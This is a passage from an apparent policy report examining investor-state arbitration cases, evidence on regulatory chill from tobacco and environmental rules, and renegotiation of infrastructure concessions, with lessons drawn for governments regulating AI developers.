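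Bear Creek claimed $522 million and received $18.2 million. Philippe Sands, the arbitrator appointed by Peru, would have halved the award because he thought the company had done too little to earn the trust of the affected communities. The majority replied that Peru had approved the company's conduct throughout. An AI developer whose customers or workers opposed its system could rely on that reasoning if the government had approved its consultation plans.

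### Spain's renewable-energy cases

In 2007 Spain offered solar and wind companies high fixed prices for their electricity, and the decree stated that later revisions would not affect plants already in operation. Investors built far more capacity than the government had planned, and the electricity system ran up a large deficit. Spain began cutting the payments in 2010, then replaced the scheme in 2013 and 2014 with one that promised only a "reasonable return". Dozens of foreign investors sued, mostly under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Their cases concerned payments rather than safety, but they show that arbitrators can interpret the same promise very differently.

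- In *Charanne v. Spain* (2016), which dealt only with the early cuts, the majority held that a decree addressed to a whole industry was not a specific commitment. Guido Santiago Tawil, later the dissenter in the Cerro Verde case, disagreed.
- In *Eiser v. Spain* (2017), the tribunal awarded €128 million without requiring a specific promise, because it considered the later changes total and unreasonable. A committee annulled the award in 2020 because one arbitrator had not disclosed his links to the investors' damages expert.
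- In *Masdar v. Spain* (2018), the ministry had confirmed in writing that particular plants qualified for the old scheme throughout their operating lives. The tribunal treated this as a specific commitment and awarded €64.5 million.

An AI company could present a licence or an official's letter as Masdar did. A regulator that confirms a system "meets all requirements for its operating life" promises more than one that confirms it meets today's rules. Even without such a letter, some tribunals may find a change too abrupt. But reducing support for an industry does not automatically breach the treaty. In 2026 a tribunal unanimously rejected a €353 million claim over Germany's new wind-power rules (Mealey's, *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany*, 2026).

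Spain has resisted paying most of the awards against it, which total more than €1 billion. Many of the investors come from other EU countries, and the EU's highest court has ruled that such investors cannot use this kind of arbitration against a member state. The European Commission also regards payment as illegal state aid. Investors have therefore tried to enforce their awards against Spanish assets in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and some have sold their awards to specialist collection firms. By January 2026 the US Supreme Court had asked the American government for its opinion on Spain's appeal against enforcement, according to IISD's *ITN Issue 1, 2026* (2026).

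Russia has not paid the Yukos awards either. An award is therefore less likely to deter a government that is prepared to fight in foreign courts for years. Most governments that want to keep attracting data centres would probably pay rather than damage their reputation, and a smaller state with assets abroad may be unable in practice to refuse.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's closure of its nuclear plants is the closest precedent for shutting down lawful facilities after a government has reassessed their risk. A 2002 law limited how much electricity each plant could still produce before closing, and companies could transfer unused amounts between plants. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 plants to as late as 2036. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Germany then closed eight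 reactors and decided to close the rest by the end of 2022.

The German government had changed its mind about whether a small chance of a catastrophe was acceptable, although the accident had revealed no new defect in the country's reactors. The companies had obeyed the law throughout.

Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company with shares in the Brunsbüttel and Krümmel plants, filed a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2012. It asked for €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. Vattenfall and the German companies E.ON and RWE also complained to Germany's Constitutional Court.

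The court ruled in December 2016 that the phase-out was largely constitutional. Parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to close the plants sooner, even without new findings about their dangers. The closures were not an expropriation, because the state had restricted the plants' use without acquiring them. The companies had no right to compensation for the extra electricity that the 2010 extension would have let them produce.

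But the court found two faults in the law. The fixed closing dates prevented Vattenfall and RWE from using up their 2002 allowances in their own plants, whereas their competitors could use up theirs. The law also did not compensate companies for money they spent on their plants during the few months when they could rely on the extension. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but in 2020 the court held that it did not meet the requirements of the first ruling. Nuclear Engineering International noted that, under the 2018 law, companies would not have known what they were owed until 2023.

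In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay energy companies €2.428 billion over the nuclear phase-out, according to AFP's *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear exit* (2021). Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's subsidiary PreussenElektra €42.5 million. In return, the companies withdrew all their cases, including the treaty claim, before the tribunal had decided liability. The government said the agreement did not affect the phase-out, NucNet (2021) reported. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis.

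Clean Energy Wire reported that the environmental group BUND thought the settlement sum much too high, while Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the environment ministry, said it was significantly lower than the amount at stake in the arbitration. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argued that €1.4 billion was about the most Vattenfall could have hoped for from the tribunal, because investors usually inflate their claims. In its *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*, Vattenfall called the sum a conservative implementation of the court's rulings.

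The treaty claim may have strengthened Vattenfall's bargaining position, but it cannot explain the whole settlement, because much of Germany's liability arose under its own constitution. RWE received €880 million even though, as a German company, it could not use the treaty against its own government.

The court's distinction between lost profits and money spent in reliance on the state would also be useful for AI. Suppose a government extends a developer's licence by ten years, the developer spends $50 million on new safety equipment as a result, and the government bans the system six months later. Under the German approach, the developer would have a good claim to the $50 million but not to ten years of expected profits. This largely avoids the over-investment that Kaplow feared, because the state pays only for spending it encouraged.

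### How tribunals calculate damages

The largest awards usually come from the discounted cash flow method. Experts forecast what the investment would have earned each year if the state had not breached the treaty. They then reduce each year's figure by a discount rate and add up the results. The discount rate accounts for risk and for money being worth more today than later.

Suppose an AI company has spent $20 million on a project and expects it to earn $30 million a year for twenty years. At a discount rate of 10%, the first year's earnings are worth $27.3 million today and the twentieth year's only $4.5 million. Even so, the company's claim would be almost thirteen times what it had spent.

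| Assumptions | Value today ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 20 years of earnings, 10% discount rate | 255 |
| 20 years of earnings, 15% discount rate | 188 |
| 20 years, 10% discount rate, 10% chance each year that the product becomes obsolete | 133 |
| 2 years of earnings, 10% discount rate | 52 |
| Money spent so far | 20 |

Investors defend the method by arguing that international law requires full reparation. They say that a company buys a project for its future earnings, and that a state that only had to refund the costs could wait for a risky project to succeed and then take it cheaply. Windstream argued that its own earnings were predictable because the contract guaranteed a price for twenty years, and that its experts' discount rate already allowed for possible delays.

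Critics reply that a forecast for an unbuilt project is mostly guesswork. Canada called Windstream's project speculative and unrealistic. Brattle, the consultancy that advised Peru in the Bear Creek case, reports in *Damages from expropriation of silver mining project* that the state's experts pointed out that Bear Creek's claim was inconsistent with the stock market's valuation of the whole company before the revocation. Iberrakene and colleagues add that tribunals have sometimes compensated investors for expected profits even when the company had not yet made a final decision to invest. They think the prospect of such awards leads some companies to sue without negotiating first.

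The result also depends heavily on the valuation date and the experts' assumptions. Windstream's experts valued its project at CAD 278 million to CAD 370 million as of May 2012, assuming a five-kilometre exclusion zone. On the same assumption, they valued it at CAD 460 million to CAD 566 million as of June 2015, although nobody had built anything in between. They also calculated that if Ontario had imposed a three-year pause and then lifted it, the 2012 value would have been only about 2% lower, because they assumed that the province would eventually approve the turbines. An AI developer could likewise assume that its model would have passed a safety test that the regulator never held.

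Neither tribunal accepted the forecasts. In the Canadian case, the arbitrators valued the project at €70,000 per megawatt, based on sales of other offshore wind projects at a similarly early stage. For 300 megawatts this came to €21 million, or CAD 31.2 million. They subtracted a CAD 6 million security deposit that Windstream still held, which left CAD 25.2 million. As a check, they estimated that the company had spent CAD 8 million to CAD 10 million. In the Peruvian case, all three arbitrators refused to award expected profits for a mine that had never produced anything, and the company recovered only what it had invested.

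A mining company in Mexico had a similar result in 2026. *Split Tribunal Awards Mining Company $15.8M In NAFTA Claim Against Mexico* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company was awarded $15.8 million for the closure of one of its operations, a fraction of what it had sought.

Discounting future profits works better for valuing a data centre with long leases and several years of accounts than for valuing a new AI model. Competitors may overtake a model within two years, so it may have only a short period of profits to discount. The company that owns it might still claim twenty years of earnings by arguing that it would have kept releasing better models, but the tribunal would then have to guess how well those unknown products would have sold.

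### Acting before the science is settled

The Ontario case suggests that when a government doesn't yet know how dangerous an AI system is, suspending it indefinitely can carry more legal risk than finishing the research or imposing a definite ban. Suppose a regulator suspends AI systems that control chemical plants until a public institute has designed a test for them. If the institute then loses its funding and the suspension continues, the regulator will have repeated Ontario's mistake. It could avoid this by setting a deadline for the test and deciding in advance what will happen if the institute cannot produce a test. This would also be better for the public, because someone would have to find out whether the danger is real.

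International agreement would help a government justify a new safety rule. Uruguay could point to a detailed treaty and decades of research on smoking. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires governments to assess and reduce risks but does not specify technical safeguards. The first country to respond to a newly discovered fault would therefore rely mainly on its own evidence. *Methanex* and *Chemtura* indicate that a serious study by qualified scientists can be enough, even if the company's experts disagree.

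Keeping that evidence may be harder for AI than for pesticides. A regulator might act on a demonstration that a model can help people attack a water system, and want to keep the details secret. The developer might also own the records, and could change or withdraw the model before anyone else tested it. A government that could not produce its evidence years later would face the same difficulty as Peru. To reduce that risk, it could preserve the test results and a copy of the model, state the safety reason in the order, and give the company a chance to respond. In an emergency, it could hold the hearing soon after issuing the order. National-security exceptions may offer a separate defence.

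Governments also regulate AI for several reasons at once. A rule that foreign models must pass a safety test might protect the public and give domestic developers time to catch up. Ontario's mixed motives did not make its moratorium unlawful, because the tribunal could not find that the other concerns predominated. If officials' emails showed that they designed the test mainly to keep out a foreign competitor, the defence would probably fail even if the model was unsafe. Applying the test to domestic models too would be the most convincing evidence of good faith.

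The wording of the treaty could still change the result. According to UNCTAD, three-quarters of the investment-protection treaties signed between 2021 and 2025 contain an exception for good-faith measures in the public interest. But 85% of the treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier, and investors relied on treaties signed before 2010 in about nine out of ten cases in 2025. A company challenging an AI safety rule would therefore probably invoke a treaty negotiated without AI in mind.

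## Whether the threat of arbitration delays regulation: statistics, interviews and case histories

Philip Morris lost its claims against Uruguay and Australia, but the cases took years. In the meantime, other governments had to decide whether to copy the tobacco rules it had challenged. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, argues that a company can profit from such a claim even if it expects to lose. Suppose the legal fees are $10 million, and six other governments postpone a similar rule by two years while they wait for the result. If each year of delay is worth $2 million to the company in each country, it gains $24 million, or $14 million after fees.

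An AI developer could make the same calculation before suing the first country to require a new safety test. Researchers disagree about how often governments hold back regulation for fear of arbitration, partly because they have studied different kinds of regulatory chill.

### Types of chill

Tienhaara divides regulatory chill into internalization, threat and cross-border chill. Berge and Berger divide it into anticipatory, specific-response and precedential chill. The two lists overlap and together give four types.

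| Type | What triggers it | Who holds back | How researchers can study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory (Tienhaara's "internalization") | The general possibility of a claim | Officials drafting any rule that affects foreign investors | Interviews and surveys |
| Specific-response (Tienhaara's "threat") | A company's threat or an actual claim | The government that receives it | Case histories; statistics once there is a claim |
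| Precedential | A finished case or settlement | The government that lost or settled | Statistics |
| Cross-border | A claim against another country | Governments considering a similar rule | Statistics, interviews and case histories |

Suppose a transport ministry considers a rule that a person must supervise every self-driving lorry remotely. If officials never draft the rule because they assume that foreign operators would sue, the chill is anticipatory. If they drop the draft after an operator's lawyers write to the minister, it is specific-response chill. The chill is precedential if they hold back because the country has just lost a case about self-driving taxis, and cross-border if they are waiting for a neighbour's case to end.

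Anticipatory chill could affect the most rules, because no company has to do anything to cause it. A threat can work even on officials who know nothing about investment law, and Tienhaara suggests it may work better on them because they are less likely to notice a bluff.

### Why chill is hard to measure

Researchers want to count rules that governments did not issue. To show that the threat of arbitration was the reason, they have to establish what the government would have done without it, which is hard because governments often abandon proposals over cost, elections or lack of interest.

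Companies also pressure governments in several ways at once, by lobbying, threatening to leave and warning of job losses. In Australia, the tobacco industry advertised against plain packaging, arguing partly that the law would waste taxpayers' money on litigation. If the government had given in, nobody could have said how much was due to the legal claim and how much to the advertisements.

Few of the people involved want to discuss whether a threat of arbitration delayed a regulation. A minister who dropped a health rule to avoid an arbitration claim would have to admit to putting the budget ahead of public health, and might also have to defend the treaty that allowed the claim. The company that made the threat has no reason to publicise its success either.

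Berge and Berger add that researchers often seem to have chosen their cases because chill had apparently occurred. Suppose a company threatens ten governments and two give in. Researchers may write about only those two, while the other eight rules look like ordinary legislation. Every published case would then show chill, even though the threat failed eight times out of ten. Evidence against chill is also hard to interpret, because outsiders can't distinguish a government that weighed the legal risk and went ahead from one that never considered it.

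### Tobacco rules after the Philip Morris claims

The best statistical evidence for cross-border chill comes from tobacco. In *Information and risk*, Carolina Moehlecke compared anti-smoking policies that companies or governments had challenged in international lawsuits with similar unchallenged policies, using monthly data on 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. The challenged policies spread more slowly while the cases were going on.

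This comparison is better than checking whether countries adopted fewer tobacco rules after Philip Morris sued Uruguay in 2010, because a recession or a loss of interest in tobacco control would probably have slowed both groups of policies. Its main weakness is that companies choose which rules to challenge. They are likely to sue over the rules that threaten their profits most, and those may also be the hardest to get through a parliament.

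Moehlecke also used interviews and documents to find out why governments had waited. Those with little experience of arbitration wanted to learn more about the cases before taking the same risk. Once this information was available, developed countries decided they could bear the risk of a lawsuit and promptly adopted the policies, but developing countries did not. According to Iberrakene and colleagues, a 2020 article by Moehlecke found similarly that the claims against Uruguay and Australia affected both rich and poor countries, but that the effects lasted longer in the poor ones.

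*Globalization without cosmopolitanism*, an economics thesis by Delpeuch (2023), tested whether a new dispute over tobacco rules made other countries less likely to adopt such rules. The start of a dispute was associated with a statistically significant drop in the probability of adoption. This supports Moehlecke's result but is not fully independent of it, since both studies rely on a handful of disputes in one industry. If Philip Morris was unusually good at deterring governments, both studies would overstate the effect of an ordinary claim.

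### Environmental rules and well-organised governments

Berge and Berger asked whether claims reduce regulation in the country a company has sued. Their 2019 working paper covers 855 treaty cases against 112 countries. For each country, they counted the environmental laws, regulations and policies issued each year from 1990 to 2017, using a database kept by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They tested whether a country issued fewer when it had more cases pending, or in the year after it lost one. In effect, they compared each country with itself in other years, after allowing for changes in factors such as population, income and pollution.

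They thought regulatory chill was likely to appear in environmental policy, because residents bear most of the harm from pollution while the government has to pay any arbitration award.

Even so, they found no overall effect from either pending or lost cases. The result changed when they accounted for how well each state's administration worked. On their index of regulatory capacity, which runs from about −2 to 2, pending cases were associated with less environmental regulation only in countries scoring about 1.5 or more. Seven countries had an average score that high: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In countries scoring up to about 0.5, such as Mexico and Turkey, more pending cases were associated with more regulation.

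Berge and Berger had predicted the chill in high-capacity states. In a well-organised government, news of a claim reaches the officials who draft similar rules, and lawyers may hold up those rules while they assess the risk. Berge and Berger suspect that in low-capacity states the news never reaches the regulators, who carry on as before. But the link between claims and additional regulation might also arise because a government that issues many new rules gives investors more to sue about.

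Three limitations matter for anyone applying these results to safety rules:

- The method counts every law or regulation equally. If a country normally issues 40 a year and a claim stops the most important one, the total falls by only 2.5%, which is easy to miss.
- The 133 cases classed as environmental include disputes about renewable-energy subsidies. Many investors in those cases, such as the ones who sued Spain, were objecting to cuts in support for clean energy.
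- The chill in high-capacity states appeared when the researchers used the logarithm of the number of laws, which measures proportional changes, but not when they used the number itself. An alternative test based on changes from one year to the next gave much the same result either way.

The published article *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021) also reports a stronger negative relationship in states with high bureaucratic capacity than in states with low capacity.

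*Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke and colleagues, 2023) found that host states abandoned nearly 24% of the regulations that investors disputed in arbitration between 1987 and 2017. Arbitration was probably not the reason in every case, because some of these rules may have been badly designed or unpopular, and governments also abandon rules that nobody has challenged.

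### Why the statistical results seem to conflict

Moehlecke found longer delays in developing countries, but Berge and Berger found regulatory chill only in states with capable administrations, most of which are rich. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things at different times.

Moehlecke followed specific tobacco policies across borders, including in countries that had not been sued. Berge and Berger counted all environmental rules in the country facing the claim, so their method could not detect a delay in a neighbouring country. The chill they found occurred while cases were pending, and Moehlecke also found that governments in rich countries waited during that period. In her study, rich and poor countries differed mainly after the cases had produced information.

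One plausible account is that a capable government notices the risk of arbitration, pauses its regulation, and resumes once it knows more. A poorer government may not notice a case against another country, but it has more reason to stay cautious after a company threatens it directly or a case becomes as famous as those brought by Philip Morris. Defending a case at ICSID costs a government almost $5 million on average, according to figures cited by Berge and Berger, so a small country's finance ministry may consider even a winning case unaffordable. Uruguay has acknowledged that it could not have defended its tobacco rules without money from a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

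Part of the disagreement remains. Berge and Berger found that losing a case did not have a stronger effect on regulation in low-income countries. If lack of money fully explained Moehlecke's result, one would expect at least a slightly stronger effect in those countries. Tobacco companies may have been more persistent than most investors.

### What officials told researchers

Interviews can provide evidence about rules that officials never proposed, and most of this evidence comes from Canada. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott, two legal scholars, interviewed more than 50 environment and trade officials in Ontario. According to IISD's *Regulatory chill*, a summary of the study, they asked whether the prospect of claims by foreign investors had changed how the government vetted environmental decisions internally. They found that ministries had changed their procedures to account for the risk,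 that government lawyers were central to assessing it, and that officials had altered some policies as a result.

Christine Côté reached nearly the opposite conclusion in her doctoral research on federal health, safety and environmental regulation in Canada. According to Berge and Berger, she interviewed more than 100 officials and found no consistent evidence of chill. Most regulators knew little about investment arbitration, though the most senior officials and those in agencies that had been involved in a dispute were more aware of it. In *Is It Chilly Out There?*, a later summary of her research, Côté describes the empirical support for the chill hypothesis as weak.

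Tienhaara thinks both studies could be right. An engineer who drafts a pesticide rule may never have heard of arbitration, but the draft later goes to a lawyer who has. Canada requires officials to consider the trade and investment implications of new regulations. If the lawyer asks for a weaker version, the engineer may remember the request as ordinary legal advice. Toby Landau, a leading arbitration lawyer, told Australian radio that he had no doubt regulatory chill exists, and that several governments had asked him to advise on whether a planned policy might lead to investor claims.

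Legal review doesn't always weaken a rule. A lawyer might tell the regulator that the rule is safe to adopt, or suggest recording the evidence more carefully, which Peru failed to do in the Bear Creek case. UNCTAD has helped Peru, Guatemala, Panama and the Dominican Republic set up systems to prevent investment disputes. Tienhaara notes that nobody has properly assessed whether such systems make regulators more timid or more confident.

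In a third study, Mavluda Sattorova and two colleagues interviewed officials in Nigeria, Turkey and Uzbekistan. They found that regulators paid relatively little attention to investment treaties, although investors had sued all three countries several times. This fits Berge and Berger's idea that information about claims often fails to reach regulators in states with weaker administrations.

Interviews have their own bias, since officials may not remember why a proposal failed years ago, and those who dislike investment treaties may be quicker to blame them. Still, the Ontario study gives the most direct evidence of anticipatory chill, because people who took part in the decisions described how the legal risk had affected those decisions.

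### Plain packaging in Australia and New Zealand

Plain packaging laws remove logos and brand colours from cigarette packets. Australia announced its plan in 2010, passed the law in November 2011 and put it into effect in December 2012. Philip Morris's Hong Kong subsidiary began arbitration against Australia in 2011. Tobacco companies also sued in Australia's highest court, which rejected their case in August 2012. Several countries complained to the World Trade Organization.

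Australia kept its plain packaging law throughout the dispute. In December 2015 the investment tribunal refused to hear Philip Morris's claim because the company had moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong, when the dispute was already foreseeable, in order to use a treaty. Rimmer, in *The Chilling Effect*, therefore treats the case as a lesson about abuse of process. The tribunal never decided whether plain packaging breached the treaty, so other governments learned little about that from the ruling.

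New Zealand announced in early 2013 that it also intended to introduce plain packaging. A government representative warned that tobacco companies might bring legal challenges "as we have seen in Australia" and said the government would have to manage the risk. Parliament did not pass the law until September 2016, nine months after Australia's victory and two months after Uruguay's. The legal scholars Lukasz Gruszczynski and Jonathan Bonnitcha regard New Zealand's delay as a clear case of regulatory chill.

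The government's statement makes New Zealand the best-documented example of cross-border chill, but it does not prove that investment arbitration caused the whole delay. The representative spoke of legal challenges in general, which included the trade complaints. Ireland and the United Kingdom had also passed plain packaging laws in March 2015, so New Zealand may have acted partly because it would no longer be almost the only country with such a law. But it passed its law well before the World Trade Organization ruled on Australia's in 2018, which suggests that it had not been waiting for the trade dispute to be resolved.

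Other governments were less cautious. Ireland and the United Kingdom acted before the Australian case had ended. According to Cancer Council Victoria's *Timeline and international developments*, Uruguay's president said in November 2015 that his government was considering plain packaging. Philip Morris was still suing the country over its existing rules at the time. Researchers have cited possible delays in several poorer countries, including Namibia, Togo and Gabon. Tobacco companies threatened Namibia and Togo directly, so it is harder to separate the effect of the Australian case from that of the threats.

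*Dow AgroSciences v. Canada* shows that an arbitration claim can fail to discourage similar regulation. In 2003 Quebec banned the weedkiller 2,4-D for cosmetic uses such as lawn care, as a precaution while the science was inconclusive. Dow claimed only CAD 2 million, less than an average case costs, so several observers suspected that its real aim was to discourage similar bans elsewhere in Canada. The parties settled, and Tienhaara found no sign that the claim had harmed Canadian pesticide regulation.

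### The water permit at Moorburg

The Moorburg dispute may be an example of a specific response to a claim. Vattenfall was building a coal-fired power station at Moorburg, beside the river Elbe in Hamburg. The city's 2008 water permit limited how much river water the plant could take for cooling and how warm the water could be when returned. In 2009 Vattenfall began arbitration against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, claiming about €1.4 billion. The parties settled in 2010, and Hamburg issued a more favourable permit.

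Vattenfall had also challenged the permit in a local court, and the new permit was part of that case's settlement. So although the sequence of events looks like chill, a German court might have relaxed the conditions even without the treaty. Local politics mattered too, because the Greens had campaigned against the plant before entering the city's government. Vattenfall argued that the city had set stricter conditions than it had led the company to expect. If so, the treaty may have helped enforce a promise, which is what its supporters want it to do.

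But the original concern about the river had some basis. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that Germany had approved the plant without properly assessing its effects on protected fish. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if it dropped a safety condition to settle with a developer and researchers later confirmed the danger. It might then need to reopen the settlement with a company that had already relied on the new terms.

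### Mining in protected forests

In 1999 Indonesia banned open-pit mining in protected forests, which help prevent floods, erosion and the intrusion of seawater. Several foreign companies already had mines or exploration contracts in these forests, including on the island of Halmahera, and some threatened arbitration. The environment minister said that Indonesia could face compensation claims it could not pay. In 2004 the government allowed 13 companies with earlier contracts to continue despite the ban.

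Berge and Berger think the threats very plausibly influenced the decision, given the timing and the minister's remark, but accept that the exact cause is hard to establish. Mining also brought jobs and revenue, and Indonesia was still trying to win back investors after the 1997 Asian financial crisis. Officials could also have thought it unfair to apply the ban to companies that had invested under the old rules, even if nobody had threatened to sue.

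Whatever the reason, the outcome was lock-in. Existing companies could operate in forests that the law treated as too important to mine, and only new companies had to obey the ban.

Ghana's experience suggests that a threat can work without a strong legal basis. The government suspended mining in forest reserves in 1996 but later allowed a small group of American, Canadian and South African companies to mine there after they threatened arbitration. People in Ghana at the time told Tienhaara that the government feared damage to its reputation among investors more than losing the case. Neither Canada nor South Africa had an investment treaty in force with Ghana, although companies can sometimes get treaty protection through a subsidiary in a third country.

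El Salvador refused a gold-mining permit to the company Pacific Rim on environmental grounds, and the company brought an arbitration claim in 2009. The country's president said he would rather pay than grant the permit. El Salvador is poorer than many of the countries that appear to have given in to threats, so national income alone cannot explain which governments resist.

### Whether the deterred rules were worth having

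Defenders of investment arbitration reject much of this evidence. Lavranos (2016), in *After Philip Morris II*, calls regulatory chill a myth and says the two Philip Morris cases disprove it because both countries kept their laws and won. The legal scholars Jack Coe and Noah Rubins argued in 2005 that a government adopting genuine public-interest rules has little to fear from a threat of arbitration.

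The victories show that a determined government can keep a well-supported rule. They are weaker evidence about governments that never adopted one, and Uruguay's dependence on outside money suggests that some countries could not afford to defend a lawful rule. Chriki (2020) compares these arbitration claims to SLAPPs, lawsuits that companies bring to wear down their critics with legal costs, and argues that a company that can more easily pay these costs can push a state to settle regardless of the merits. A government with mixed motives, like Ontario's, also cannot be sure in advance that a tribunal will consider its measure genuine.

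A better defence of the treaties is that they are supposed to deter arbitrary or protectionist rules. Berge and Berger say that pausing regulation while a case is pending may be good governance, because officials are checking whether their plans comply with the country's obligations.

The statistical studies can't show whether the delayed rules were good or bad, because they count rules without judging their quality. Plain packaging was a public-health measure, and an Australian-style law survived every major legal challenge, so it is hard to argue that delaying it prevented bad regulation. The Hamburg permit is more ambiguous. The results from Nigeria, Turkey and Uzbekistan are a problem both for the view that treaties deter regulators and for the view that treaties improve regulation, since regulators there hardly know about them.

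Arbitration claims have probably delayed certain conspicuous rules, especially in countries that were watching another country's case. The strongest evidence for this comes from tobacco. There is no good evidence that claims reduce regulation generally. Anticipatory chill is the least well understood form of chill, because the two large interview studies disagree even about Canada.

### Conditions that AI regulators share

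AI safety rules have several of the features that made tobacco packaging rules vulnerable to cross-border chill, in which a company's arbitration claim against one country deters others from adopting the same rule. Tienhaara expects companies to use this strategy when a rule affects a type of investment found in many countries, is easy to copy, and is likely to spread. A requirement that developers let outsiders test a model before release would meet all three conditions. A few large companies, which can afford to lose a case, sell the same models almost everywhere, so one claim against the first country to require testing could protect their business in dozens of others.

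The science is also more contested than it was for tobacco, so lawyers for the first country to regulate would struggle to predict how a tribunal would judge its evidence. Other governments would have a good reason to wait, even if they thought the danger was real.

Waiting also does more harm with AI. The cases in Berge and Berger's data took an average of 3.78 years. Cigarettes changed very little during the roughly three years New Zealand waited, so its law was still useful afterwards. In the same period, an AI developer would probably replace its models several times, and a rule designed for the early models might no longer address the main danger. Ministries may also have bought the unsafe systems by then, which would make a strict rule more expensive to adopt.

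Berge and Berger's results suggest that rich countries face the risk too. The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada all have government bodies that study the safety of advanced AI, and all three rank in the top seven for average capacity in the data. Government lawyers there are well placed to notice a claim against a similar rule and recommend a pause.

There are also reasons to expect less regulatory chill in AI than in tobacco. Plain packaging threatened the value of the tobacco industry's brands, and the companies had little public goodwill to lose. Most proposed AI safety rules would raise a developer's costs but leave its main product on the market. AI companies also want contracts from the governments they might sue, and some care about their reputation for safety. The American engineering company Bechtel dropped a claim against Bolivia after an international protest campaign,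 which suggests that publicity can deter a company that cares about its reputation. A developer facing a complete ban on its most profitable system would have less to lose by suing, and its position would be closer to Philip Morris's.

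## How often long contracts are renegotiated: data on infrastructure concessions

The parties to a contract can change it whenever they both agree, without any threat of arbitration. In infrastructure they often do, usually within a few years of signing, so a concession to run a public service is less fixed than its official term suggests. This is encouraging for a government that may need to add a safety rule to a long AI contract. But in Latin America, the best-documented region, the changes usually benefited the operator at the public's expense.

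### Latin American concessions, 1985 to 2000

The World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch assembled the best-known data in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), which examined nearly 1,000 contracts from 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries. He excluded scheduled price reviews and counted as renegotiations only significant changes that the contract had not provided for, such as a new investment plan or a longer term.

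By 2000 governments and operators had renegotiated 30% of the contracts, or 41.5% excluding telecommunications, where most of the deals were privatisations rather than concessions. The share was about 10% in electricity, 55% in transport and 74% in water and sanitation. Renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, although the contracts were meant to run for 15 to 30 years.

Many of these contracts were still young in 2000, so the final shares renegotiated were probably higher. *Public Private Partnerships for Transport Infrastructure* (Makovsek, Hasselgren and Perkins, 2015) cites a later World Bank count for the same region, covering 1990 to 2013, which found that 68% of all contracts and 92% of water contracts had been renegotiated.

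Operators asked for 61% of the renegotiations in Guasch's data, governments for 26%, and both together for the rest. The table shows the most common results.

| Change | Share of renegotiated contracts |
|---|---|
| Later deadlines for investment | 69% |
| Less investment | 62% |
| Higher prices for users | 62% |
| More costs passed on to users automatically | 59% |
| Longer concession | 38% |
| Lower prices for users | 19% |
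| Earlier deadlines for investment | 18% |

Operators usually argued that the contract had lost its financial balance, which is also the idea behind economic equilibrium clauses. If a hospital's AI supplier won similar changes to its contract, it might postpone an outside test it had promised and charge more for the service. So renegotiation can weaken safety commitments as easily as it can add them.

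The data also leave out failed requests. If a city asked for a safer treatment plant and the operator refused, the contract stayed the same, so Guasch did not count the request. His figures therefore don't measure how often a government gets a change that the operator opposes.

### Roads in Chile, Colombia and Peru

*Opening the Black Box of Contract Renegotiations* (Bitran, Nieto-Parra and Robledo, 2013) covers 61 of the 62 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru between 1993 and 2010. The parties had changed 50 of them, more than 540 times in all, and first changed each of these within three years of signing. Governments led more of the renegotiations than companies did. Renegotiations that added new roads or other works during a government's last year in office were especially expensive.

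*Soft budgets and endogenous renegotiations in transport PPPs* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2019) used the same data for the 59 concessions with complete records.

| | Chile | Colombia | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 20 | 25 | 14 |
| Concessions renegotiated | 17 | 21 | 10 |
| Average number of renegotiations per concession | 2.9 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| Average years to the first renegotiation | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
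| Average cost to the state, relative to average initial investment | 16.5% | 85.1% | 13.7% |

In all three countries, the parties agreed on more than 45% of the renegotiated amounts during construction. If unforeseen events caused most renegotiations, one would expect more of them in later years. Engel and his co-authors think politics explains the timing better. A president who wants a bypass before the next election can ask Congress for the money or ask the company that is already building the motorway. The company in effect lends the president the money, because it builds now and later governments pay through higher tolls or a longer concession. It can safely agree to this because the contract binds whoever wins the election.

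In one of their examples, the Chilean government wanted large drains to carry away rainwater after floods in Santiago in 2001, but did not want to pay for them from its budget. It changed the contracts of three urban motorways so that the concessionaires would build the drains. The works cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and payments were to begin several years later. The government added flood protection to contracts written for something else, but it avoided the normal budget process and left later governments to pay.

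Since 2010 Chile has required the government to put such additions out to tender. The existing concessionaire may not bid, and an independent panel reviews renegotiations. According to Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2020), in *Public–Private Partnerships*, the amount renegotiated during construction fell from 27.6% of investment in transport concessions to 0.9%. The reform may not be the only cause, because after 2006 Chile also came to rely on contracts that last until the company has collected an agreed total revenue, which the parties renegotiate less often. Engel and colleagues had also pointed out a year earlier that a tender does not stop a government from passing the cost to its successors.

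### Newer data from Europe and elsewhere

Renegotiation is also common outside Latin America, but it favours operators less clearly. GI Hub, an infrastructure body set up by the G20, examined 146 projects around the world that had secured their financing between 2005 and 2015. The parties had renegotiated 48 of them, or 33%. Because many of the projects were recent, GI Hub also estimated that almost 20% were renegotiated by the fourth year and 45% by the tenth. Companies and governments started renegotiations equally often. Prices rose in 13 cases and fell in 10.

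Nine of the 48 renegotiations followed a change in regulation or policy. This is the best indication in the global data of how often a new safety rule leads to renegotiation, but it also includes policies unrelated to safety. Higher costs were the most common cause, with 17 cases.

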